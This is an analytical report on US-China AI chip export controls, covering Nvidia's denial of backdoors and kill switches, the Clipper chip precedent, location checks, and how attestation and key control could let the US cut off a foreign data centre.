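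The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, the price Burga uses for the older H100, that would be about 96,000 chips. The rest of the stockpile may date from earlier quarters, Nvidia may not yet have counted it as sold, or the estimate may be too high. Even 100,000 idle chips would be a strong sign of official reluctance, because the companies clearly wanted them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

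On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Beijing's limits are an obvious possibility, since there was little point in adding to the stock in Hong Kong, but pressure in Washington may also explain the decision. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", which could refer to either government's actions.

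Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia hardware. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the cards are delivered, China will be receiving far more Nvidia hardware than it did when the CAC questioned the H20, although each card will be less powerful than an H200.

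### Official reactions in 2026

Chinese officials kept criticizing US chip controls in 2026, but their language changed. In June, after BIS moved to close what it saw as loopholes in the chip rules, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the US was abusing export controls and harming Chinese companies. Xinhua's account of her answer, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026), does not mention backdoors.

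The Chip Security Act drew a similar response in July, when senators were preparing to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "negative content about China" and warned of damage to supply chains. The quoted statement did not mention tracking, although the Act would require the tracking that the CAC had complained of a year earlier. The embassy may have kept to general terms because it was asked about all three bills at once.

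Beijing reacted most strongly to the November rule on remote access, which threatened the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning an attempt to apply US law outside the US, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

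Two weeks later, on 30 November, Nvidia announced location checks of its own. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US would have to use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring installed chips. Chinese officials do not appear to have responded in the first few days. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a technology article on ifeng, was surprisingly calm. It told Chinese readers that the tool was neither a GPS locator built into the chip nor a remote shutdown system. A media account on the site wrote the article, so it is weak evidence of what the government thought.

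The foreign ministry could have said more on 3 December, when a reporter asked about an American lawmaker's account that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted that some chips had been diverted to China. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that she did not know the details and that China's position on US chip controls was consistent, according to Sina News' *美议员称黄仁勋在听证会上承认，英伟达有一些芯片被转移到中国* (2026). Her colleague Guo Jiakun had given much the same answer in November about the H200s in Hong Kong and had referred reporters to the responsible authorities, according to 孟's *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应* (2026). It would have been awkward for the ministry to complain about Nvidia's new checks, because their main purpose is to catch chips that reach China without permission.

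### Why Beijing acted

China's conduct could reflect sincere concern about security, support for Chinese chipmakers or bargaining in trade talks. These motives can overlap, but each would lead China to respond differently to US concessions.

The timing of the summons favours the security explanation. The summons came eight days after the White House endorsed work on location verification. On 21 July, before the White House plan, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors through which manufacturers could control them or collect data. American lawmakers were openly discussing chips that would report their location, and some wanted to go further, so the CAC had reason to worry even without proof of a backdoor in the H20.

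The H200's treatment is harder to explain this way. The chip comes from the same company and generation as the H20, and the US licence terms require testing in an American laboratory, which ought to make a suspicious regulator more nervous. Yet Beijing let some of the country's most important technology companies install thousands of H200s. The reported preference for Chinese processors in inference could reflect a fear of remote shutdown, since losing the chips that serve millions of users would be more disruptive than interrupting a training run. The preference fits a fear of spying less well, because a company's training work includes some of its most valuable secrets.

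Support for domestic chips explains more of China's actions. The state security ministry's warning had advised people in sensitive posts to use Chinese chips and operating systems. The CAC acted about two weeks after the US agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, while American officials were saying that the chip's return would hold back Huawei. The later rationing also looks like industrial policy, because companies could get some H200s for training, where Chinese alternatives were weakest, while demand for inference went to Chinese suppliers.

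Some of that policy responded to a different security risk from the one the CAC described. The US had cut off H20 sales to China in April 2025 with a letter. A Chinese company that depended on Nvidia could lose its future supply whether or not the chips had an off switch, and the obvious protection was to buy from someone else.

Some evidence also supports the bargaining explanation. American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July, just before the summons, and the H200 offer followed a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping. In November 2026, the commerce ministry complained that the remote-access rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. Bargaining may well have affected when Beijing spoke and how forcefully. But Beijing was probably not using the backdoor allegation mainly to obtain better chips, because it had the offer of the H200 for most of 2026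 and admitted only a small share of what its own companies wanted.

The CAC's concern about future American controls was probably real, but China's wish to depend less on Nvidia probably had more influence on what it bought. The episode is therefore limited evidence about the cost of location checks. Nvidia lost H20 sales after the summons, but it also struggled to get H200s into China under licence terms that required no tracking. Dropping the Chip Security Act would probably not have brought those sales back.

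## Nvidia's case against kill switches and backdoors, August 2025

On 5 August 2025, five days after China's regulator summoned Nvidia, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that Nvidia's chips contained remote controls, explained why the company would not build them in, and argued that no government should require them.

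### One post for Washington and Beijing

Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber wrote that some policymakers wanted kill switches in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips Nvidia sells for AI, and that other people suspected the switches might already exist. American lawmakers were the obvious audience for his answer to the policymakers, and Chinese officials for his answer to the suspicion. The Chinese headline, which appears on Nvidia's *David Reber Jr*, an author page on its Chinese site, is a flat denial that the company's chips contain backdoors, kill switches or monitoring software, while the English headline can also be read as a demand.

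BusinessWorld noted at the time that the US government had not yet set any technical requirements. This let Reber choose to answer the most extreme proposal.

His denial depends on Nvidia's word. He recommends independent validation as part of good product security, but he cites no outside test of the H20 or any other chip. Some outsiders still found the denial more believable than the Chinese accusation. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier quoted the accusation on his blog without giving an opinion (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). One reader's comment quoted Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consultancy, who was sceptical of the accusation because the regulator had given so little detail. Another reader asked how anyone could send a shutdown command to a GPU, since it sits inside a server and does not handle the server's networking.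 Blog comments are weak evidence, but the question is a good one because a remote command would need help from other software on the machine, which the owner controls.

### The argument and the replies to it

Reber's case against kill switches comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A built-in disabling mechanism is a single point of failure, because one flaw or one stolen secret could stop every chip that has it.
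2. Hostile hackers will find the mechanism and use it.
3. Buyers will lose trust in the chips once they know that the mechanism exists, even if nobody uses it.
4. Therefore nobody should build one.

He also says Nvidia supports software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and security fixes, as long as the customer knows about it and consents. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

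Reber's claim about a single point of failure is weaker if several parties have to approve each shutdown. A chip could require signatures from the vendor, a US agency and perhaps the host state before shutting down, so one corrupt official or stolen key would not be enough. But every chip would still contain the same circuit for checking the signatures, and a mistake in that circuit would affect all of them. If the check were hardwired, Nvidia could not repair chips it had already sold. The claim is therefore strong against a hardwired switch but weaker against one in software.

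Chip companies already protect valuable secrets, including the keys with which they sign their own software. If Nvidia can keep those safe, it could probably keep a shutdown key safe too. But a kill switch must be reachable from outside to be useful, and each new way to reach a chip gives attackers something else to try. Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that could let one program read another's secrets, to show that governments and companies used to agree on removing weaknesses. Spectre and Meltdown are better evidence that serious unintended flaws can survive in chips for years.

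The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that American and allied institutions use the same chips as foreign buyers. An attacker who learned to trigger a switch meant for smuggled chips might disable a hospital's computers in the United States. A weakness might also remain in older chips after it was fixed in newer ones. These are good reasons to fear a universal kill switch, though Reber exaggerates how many products would need one. He lists MRI machines, casino machines and game consoles among the products that run on Nvidia's chips. The July draft of the Chip Security Act exempted products not marketed for AI data centres, an exemption that would cover much of his list.

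China's summons of Nvidia is the best evidence for the premise about trust, though Chinese technology companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips. Officials may distrust a chip because they worry about national dependence, while the companies that use it may care more about speed and price. A government can act on its distrust by restricting imports, so Nvidia may lose sales even when its customers are satisfied.

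The three premises do not by themselves establish the conclusion, because they describe the drawbacks of a kill switch and Reber does not weigh them against any benefit. His post never mentions smuggling or export controls. A supporter of kill switches could accept that they are risky and still think the risk worth taking to keep chips out of Chinese military laboratories. Reber's only reply is that governments have many other tools, which he does not name. His conclusion is still right for a kill switch in every advanced chip, because the possible damage is enormous and a smuggler can avoid the switch by keeping the chips offline.

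### How the Clipper chip worked

Reber's main historical evidence is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. It encrypted telephone calls and other communications but let the government decrypt them through key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of a secret key.

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that would encrypt calls too strongly for wiretappers to break. The government worried that criminals would buy it, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use the NSA's design and recalled the original, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories.

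A call between two Clipper devices went as follows:

1. The devices agreed on an 80-bit session key, a temporary secret for that call.
2. The sending chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key, a permanent secret that was different in every chip. Two federal agencies each held half of the information needed to rebuild the unit key.
3. The chip put the encrypted copy into a 128-bit package together with its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. It encrypted the whole package with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared, and sent it. The government called this package the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF).
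4. The receiving chip checked the LEAF and refused to decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.

To listen in, investigators recorded the call and its LEAF. They opened the LEAF with the family key, read the serial number and asked the two agencies for their halves of the unit key. With the rebuilt unit key, they could recover the session key and decrypt the conversation.

### What Blaze found, and why Clipper failed

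The weak point was the receiving chip's check of the LEAF. The chip did not have the sending chip's unit key, so it could not verify that the LEAF contained the session key. It could only test the 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed how to exploit this on a prototype card that the NSA had lent him. His program generated random strings and tested them on the card until one passed. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so an average search took 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. With 60 cards it would take less than 45 seconds. The receiving device then accepted the string as a valid LEAF and the two devices could communicate normally, but investigators who opened the LEAF would find only random bits.

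The forgery did not let anyone read another person's messages. Blaze wrote that it arguably made users safer, because it removed the government's access. Reber's description of flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software therefore makes sense mainly from the wiretapper's point of view. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is wrong to say that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor.

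The attack did not ruin the system at once. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that Clipper still met its basic aim of giving users secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. That was a fair point for live calls, since few people would wait 42 minutes for a telephone to connect, but email and stored files were much easier to hide. A 32-bit checksum would have solved the problem by lengthening the same search on one card to about five years, but the LEAF had no room for it, so the government would have had to redesign much of the system.

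One possible fix for the flaw supports Nvidia's argument better than the flaw does. Blaze considered making a chip destroy itself, or at least pause, after receiving too many false LEAFs. He warned that an attacker could then disable an honest user's device by sending it noise. A geofence has a similar weakness, because someone who blocks or corrupts its messages may be able to slow down chips that have never left Malaysia.

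Clipper failed mostly for commercial reasons. Only AT&T finished a full product with it. Software encryption was becoming almost free, while Clipper needed special hardware. Buyers also had to trust a secret NSA cipher and a growing government collection of keys, which would have attracted thieves. In 2011, Blaze thought key escrow would probably have failed even without the flaw he found.

Clipper also involved export controls, which Reber does not mention. American companies needed a State Department licence to sell strong encryption abroad, but the government offered to let them export Clipper products freely. The licence rules discouraged companies from selling strong encryption but could not make customers want Clipper. By the end of the 1990s the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the rules. This history gives some support to Reber's claim that governments have other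 tools. Blaze cites the official count for the previous year, in which investigators met encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting evidence. Chip smuggling may be harder to stop with existing tools, because BIS has so few officers to inspect sites abroad.

### Is a location check a backdoor?

Reber never mentions the Chip Security Act or location verification. He comes closest when he discusses "find my phone" features, which some had proposed as a model for GPU controls. He rejects the comparison because such features are optional and the user controls them. By that standard, a location check that the owner chooses to run is not a backdoor.

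The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation leaves out the first word of Reber's sentence, "optional", which matters because the bill would make location checks compulsory.

The supporters' case is otherwise good, but they overstate it when they say the bill forbids kill switches. A ping check cannot stop a chip or reveal what it is computing, and it is not a backdoor if the vendor discloses it and the customer agrees.

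The comparison with Clipper is still popular. Twelve days after Reber's post, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) applied it to the Chip Security Act, and so to the location checks that Reber had avoided discussing. The Fund replies that a ping check needs no new hardware, cannot read anyone's data and has no secret algorithm. The table lists the main differences.

| | Clipper | Ping-based location check | Kill switch |
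|---|---|---|---|
| What the outside party holds | Secret keys that open users' messages | Public keys that verify a chip's signature but cannot forge it | The power to issue a shutdown command |
| What it can do | Read calls it has intercepted | Rule out some locations | Disable chips |
| What a thief could do with the same powers or records | Read calls | Learn roughly where chips are, and perhaps who uses them | Disable chips |
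| How an owner could evade it | Send a false LEAF | Stop replying, or extract the chip's key and reply from elsewhere | Keep the chips offline |

Reber's strongest criticism of Clipper, that it concentrated dangerous secrets in one place, hardly applies to a location check. The chip's signing key stays inside the chip, so the server operators have no secret key to lose. They would have a list of chips and their locations, and Commerce might keep a register of users. These records would interest a foreign intelligence service, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries about exposing the location of chips in government and military systems. But someone who stole the records could not use them to read a customer's data or damage the chips.

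The flaw Blaze found in Clipper is a closer match, because it let the user deceive the government. The key theft Tee and Happel warn about would have much the same effect. The US could wrongly believe a smuggled chip was still in Malaysia, but the buyer's data would be no less secure. Clipper is therefore better evidence that a location check might fail than that it would harm Nvidia's customers.

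A better argument for Nvidia than the Clipper comparison is that a customer in the Gulf or Malaysia may distrust any channel that a foreign government has made compulsory, even one that carries only a signature and a time. Transformer interpreted Nvidia's position in August 2025 as a concern about losing foreign customers' trust, whatever the technology does. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression of growing US control. ITI (2025), an American technology lobby group, warned in a September letter that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as "tracking-free".

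It also matters whose consent Reber means. A Malaysian cloud company might accept a location check in its contract even if the Malaysian government resented it. That would satisfy Nvidia's standard because the chips' owner had agreed, although the host state had not. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the alternative to checks is tighter export limits, which also push countries towards Chinese suppliers. That is a fair answer for a buyer who would otherwise get no chips, but less persuasive for one who can already buy them without a check.

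A buyer could also fear that the tool's uses will expand. Suppose the Malaysian company agrees to monthly pings, and Washington later decides that the same software must renew an operating licence for each chip. The chips would already have the keys and the connection, so Nvidia would only need to write an update and make the company install it. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had proposed renewable licences of this kind in January 2024, and also limits on which other chips a chip could connect to. The Senate's version of the Chip Security Act also gave the Defense Department a role in the study of altering illegally acquired chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

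The July 2025 draft narrowed the checks in the bill's second stage to diversion, but a June 2026 amendment text (Huizenga, 2026) calls for mechanisms to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". "Accessed" could again cover a Chinese laboratory that rents a chip in Malaysia.

The fear that a location check will later be extended does not make it a backdoor, and Congress could reduce that fear by limiting what the software may do. The July draft did not set such limits, because its clause on kill switches did not restrict the government's other powers. Buyers who want a firm promise that a location check will never become a geofence have reason to be dissatisfied with the bill.

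### What Nvidia can already do to chips it has sold

Reber contrasts "smart software tools" with "dangerous hardware traps". The distinction is less clear in practice, because a vendor already has some power over its chips through software.

Modern GPUs generally accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This protects the owner from malicious code installed by an attacker, but it also means that only Nvidia, or someone who steals its signing key, can produce new firmware that its chips will run. Nvidia could in principle sign a version that reported a chip's location or slowed it down. The signing key is already a single point of failure of the kind Reber warns against.

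The owner normally decides whether to install an update, and a server with no outside connection will not receive one, so Nvidia cannot use signed firmware as a kill switch whenever it likes. But an owner who refuses updates misses security fixes, including repairs for flaws like Spectre, and new AI programs may need newer software from Nvidia. A vendor that stops supplying updates can therefore make a chip less useful over time without disabling anything.

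James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for a location check. Data centre operators also collect figures on each GPU's power use and temperature, which the CAIS Action Fund says could reveal when a laboratory is training a model. The Fund considers this more intrusive than a location check, which may well be true for a customer with commercial secrets. But the operator gathers those figures for its own use, whereas the bill would make it accountable to the US government.

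These features weaken the claim that location checks would open a dangerous new way into the chip. If a software update can add the check, then software updates could already change the chip's behaviour. The check would add regular contact with an outside server and a legal reason to keep that contact open. A Malaysian data centre can currently disconnect its GPUs without explanation, but under a ping requirement it would have to explain why or accept audits instead. The checking software could also contain mistakes, so an outside security review would be worth the delay.

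Nvidia later built a location tool that met Reber's standard. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* described it as opt-in software that could not disable a chip. In November 2026, Nvidia decided to require the tool for some foreign customers. This still met Reber's requirement that users know about such a tool, but no longer met his requirement that they be able to choose whether to use it.

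### What other chip companies said

No other large chipmaker appears to have published anything like Reber's post. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, had earlier told a Senate subcommittee about its measures against smuggling, none of which involved the chip itself (*Scurry Testimony*). It checked shipping documents, examined its distributors' controls and had customers sign an annual letter promising not to pass its products to forbidden countries or military users.

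Intel had faced a similar accusation in October 2024, when a Chinese industry association called for a security review of the products Intel sold in China. Intel's Chinese unit replied that it had always put product safety and quality first and would clarify any concerns with the authorities, according to CNN (2024). It did not argue about US policy, and it had less reason to than Nvidia because Congress was not then considering a bill to put location checks in chips.

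AMD and Nvidia have mostly left opposition to the bill to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which NBC News noted represents both companies. *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) rejected "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms that it called new, untested and potentially infeasible. It also repeated Reber's point about trust in American technology, but it does not show how strongly each company holds these views. In June, some technology companies signed a letter supporting the bill, including GeoComply, which sells location-checking software and would probably gain from a requirement.

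The association's doubts about feasibility are hard to reconcile with what Nvidia reportedly told Congress. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, Nvidia's staff answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. But the CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The association can still reasonably ask for larger trials before a worldwide mandate, since a demonstration on a few H100s does not show that checks would work on millions of chips. Nvidia's own objection was about trust and compulsion, which better engineering would not resolve.

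## How attestation and key control could give the US a hold over a foreign data centre

Companies increasingly want to run secret AI models on machines they do not own, and Nvidia offers confidential computing for this purpose. *Confidential AI Solutions* lists it for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Before a model's owner sends the key to decrypt the model, attestation shows the chip is genuine and running the expected software. Nvidia runs some of the services involved and an American model developer may run others, so a US government order to those companies could affect a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

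### From the chip's identity to the model's key

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process on an H100. Nvidia has published few of the details, so the researchers intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. The last step below comes from Nvidia's documentation.

1. During manufacture, a unique secret identity key goes into the chip's fuses, and Nvidia signs a digital certificate linking that key to a genuine device. The owner cannot do this or substitute a key of its own.
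2. A program called a verifier collects five certificates, which connect the chip to Nvidia's root certificate. It checks the signatures against its own copy of the root. The owner can do this alone.
3. The verifier asks an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates has been revoked. The server replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Only Nvidia can sign the reply.
4. The chip takes cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings, known as measurements, and signs a report of them. As in a ping check, the report includes a new random number from the verifier. This step needs no outside service.
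5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are Nvidia's signed list of what they should be. The owner can run the comparison, but only Nvidia can issue the list.
6. If everything matches, the user can set the chip to a "ready" state. The user makes this decision, not Nvidia.
7. A key broker checks the result and sends the protected workload its key. Whoever owns the model or data sets the conditions for releasing it.

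The last step can let an outsider control what runs. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model developer builds and signs the software, encrypts the model and writes the rules for releasing the key, while the data centre's operator looks after the machines. The key store can be in the operator's building and still follow the developer's rules. Fortanix, a Californian security company, supplies such a store as a cloud service or on the customer's premises, according to Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*.

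An owner can choose how much of the checking to do itself. Nvidia offers a cloud service that does all of it. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes an alternative that does the comparison on the owner's machine but still gets reference values and revocation replies from Nvidia's servers. Intel describes the same dependence in its own attestation service. For sites with no internet connection, or with strict rules on where data may go, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data on the premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

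Reference values for a given driver stay useful for a long time, but revocation replies soon expire. The sample reply in Nvidia's *API Documentation* was valid for one day. An owner who insists on fresh replies therefore depends on Nvidia almost continuously, even if every other part of the check runs locally.

Nvidia also controls access to these services. It announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need an account and an access key, and that requests without a key would be slowed down. A company that sells confidential computing to paying customers also needs a commercial licence. Through its reference-value service, Nvidia collects each chip's internet address and unique identity, according to the service's *Introduction*. This gives Nvidia a weak clue to the chip's location.

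### What an outsider could withhold

An outside party can already withhold keys, refuse to vouch for a chip, revoke its certificate or hold back firmware updates. A renewable permission that every chip would need to run is still a proposal. The US government runs none of the existing services, so it would have to act through Nvidia, a model developer or another supplier.

Withholding keys has the most direct effect. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the developer disables the key to its own model, which should then fail to decrypt when the machine or service next starts. It also tells operators to prepare for "emergency disablement of key release". Commercial products are moving toward this design. In April 2026 Nvidia announced a preview of Google's Gemini models on hardware at customers' own sites, protected by confidential computing.

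Nvidia could withhold attestation for a chip by closing the owner's account, no longer answering revocation checks, or not releasing the reference values for a new driver. The verifier would then report a failure, but the chip would keep working for anyone who did not require it to pass the check.

Revocation is a signed statement that a certificate is no longer valid. Each chip has its own certificate, so Nvidia could revoke the certificates of 1,000 smuggled chips without affecting any others. It can also revoke a driver or firmware version, but that affects every customer who uses it. For a revoked chip, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and obtain a replacement. The verifier also shows an error message, but nothing in the documented procedure switches the chip off.

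Suppliers have held back software before. Intel reportedly blocked some downloads in Russia and later restored them because of its warranty obligations, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A vendor still has duties to customers who have already paid it. Withheld firmware may also leak. Nvidia's signature on an update is normally the same for every customer, so a copy from a friendly data centre elsewhere would probably install.

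The nearest precedent for a renewable permission also comes from Russia. In 2022 Nvidia stopped renewing Russian companies' licences for software that divides a server's graphics cards among several users. A two-card server that had supported eight online gamers could then support only two, according to Andreikovets in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*. The cards still worked because the licence covered only the software.

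Researchers have proposed expiring operating licences that would apply to the chip itself. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), each licence covers a fixed amount of computing rather than a fixed period. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, lists hardware-enforced licensing among the ideas that still need research and development.

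*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. It would spread thousands of small circuits through each chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. At zero, the circuit blocks its part of the chip. To unlock a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. As with any expiring licence, neither a smuggler nor an honest foreign owner could avoid a shutdown by keeping the chip offline.

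This version would need new circuits in the chips, but Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version that uses security hardware the chips already contain. The firmware version would be quicker to introduce but easier to break. An owner who installs Nvidia's updates but cannot inspect them would have to trust the company not to include it in one.

### Ten thousand chips in the Gulf

Suppose a company in the UAE runs 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the US government orders American companies to stop cooperating with it. The analysis below is inferred from the documented mechanisms, and it assumes that the American companies obey at once and that the host state does not break into the chips.

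In the second arrangement, a US developer's encrypted model runs on 6,000 of the chips and an openly downloadable model on the other 4,000. In the third, each permission covers about three days of normal work.

| Arrangement | Halts at once | Decays | Carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner verifies the chips and holds the keys | Nothing that is already running | Over months: security, support for new software, the supply of spare parts | All 10,000 chips |
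| A US developer holds the keys to its own model | New copies of that model | Over weeks or months: running copies, as their servers restart | The other 4,000 chips, and the 6,000 once they have a different model |
| Every chip needs a renewable US-approved permission | Any chip that restarts | Within days: all the rest | Only equipment that needs no permission |

If the owner in the first arrangement requires a fresh revocation reply before a protected workload can start, it would notice the order within about a day. But the owner sets that rule, so it could accept older replies, or it could turn off confidential computing and run the chips normally. A tenant might be less flexible. For example, a foreign bank that keeps its own keys and releases them only to chips Nvidia currently vouches for would lose its service at the next restart. Missing updates would cause damage more slowly.

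The American developer in the second arrangement can stop releasing its key in minutes, but copies of the model that are already running have the key and would keep running until their servers restart. If, for example, 3% of them restarted each day, about 80% would still be running after a week and 40% after a month. The developer also writes the software around the model, so it could require each copy to get renewed approval every hour. If it then withheld approval, the whole service would stop within an hour. A buyer should find out before signing whether the software has this requirement.

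A security update to the firmware changes the chip's measurements, and Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* explains that the key store will then withhold production keys until someone approves the new measurements. The developer could no longer approve them, so the owner would have to leave a known flaw unrepaired or lose the model.

Keeping the key store in Abu Dhabi would give the data centre's owner only limited protection. If the owner cut the building off from the internet before the developer's command arrived, the store might keep releasing keys. But Nvidia's tests require attestation to fail when revocation data is missing or out of date, and the sample reply was valid for a day, so a store that follows those rules would soon stop releasing keys even without the command.

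The third arrangement would have no apparent effect in the first minutes. If renewals were spread evenly over three days, about 3,300 chips would stop each day. Petrie's allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so the owner could make it last longer by saving it for urgent work, such as a hospital's. But a power cut would reset every allowance to zero. The owner also could not install its own key, because the design fixes the approving party's public key in the circuit.

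### How far the host should worry

The host is right that renewable permissions would give whoever signs the licences control over every use of the chips, including work with no connection to the dispute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes new export controls among the reasons for refusing an extension, so a data centre that had obeyed every rule could still lose the use of its chips. Petrie warns that destroying all the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and he recommends keeping several backups in different places.

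The host is also right that it cannot fully check what it has bought. Most of the software behind Nvidia's confidential computing is closed. Gu and colleagues read through the H100's control registers, which hold the settings a computer uses to manage the chip. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the readings returned a value. In confidential mode, nearly all returned zero, which helps protect against a prying operator, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia has not published what all of these registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain. They did not find a remote off switch, and the exposed registers are not evidence of one. Even outside testers rely on the vendors. The security company CENSUS used Nvidia's and Intel's own attestation services when it examined H100s on Google's cloud.

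According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the lowest layers of firmware in AMD and Intel processors are also closed, but they are the same for every user, so a data centre's operator cannot alter them to attack one customer. This does not address the Gulf buyer's worry that the manufacturer, which can sign new firmware, could act on its government's orders.

The worry that attestation is a kill switch goes too far. The closest thing to an off switch in the current design is the ready state, a software setting on the customer's own machine. According to Nvidia's (2025) operations guide, if the ready state returns to zero after attestation, the driver fails to load until the whole virtual machine resets. The guide presents changing the setting as a mistake to avoid.

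The loss in the second arrangement may also be smaller than it seems. The owner would keep the chips and lose access to a model it never possessed. Its usual alternative is to rent the same model over the internet, where the developer could cut it off immediately. Running the model on its own premises at least lets the owner keep its prompts and results hidden from the developer.

The operator also has some power, because confidential computing protects a workload's secrecy but does not guarantee that it will run. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that whoever operates the machines can refuse to start a workload or shut it down. A US developer serving paying customers from Gulf servers would therefore also risk losing business in a dispute.

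### Designs that would reduce the hold

A local verifier with stored reference values is the easiest change, because most of it already exists. The host would also need the right to keep using the stored data if its agreement with Nvidia ended, and rules that treat a revocation reply as valid for, say, 30 days. The US would then find it harder to cut off a chip whose identity key had been stolen, because an impostor using that key could pass the owner's check for up to a month after Nvidia revoked it.

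The US could still check the chips itself if the owner's verifier decided whether work could start. An American verifier could send each chip a random number and separately check the signed report it returned. Washington would learn which chips had answered and what firmware they were running, but would have no control over the work. This is probably the best compromise available for an ordinary export condition.

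Sharing custody of the signing keys, which Petrie suggests mainly as a protection against theft, may not protect the host state from a US shutdown. Suppose the US, the UAE and a third country each hold a share. If a permission needs all three, the US can still stop every chip by refusing to sign. If it needs any two, the UAE and the third country can keep the chips running without the US. But those two could also license chips that had been diverted to China, so American officials would be giving up most of what they wanted the mechanism for.

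A model developer has even less reason to share its key. If the other parties could combine their shares of the key without the developer, they could decrypt and copy the model. The host would do better to ask for a contractual notice period during which the developer must keep approving restarts.

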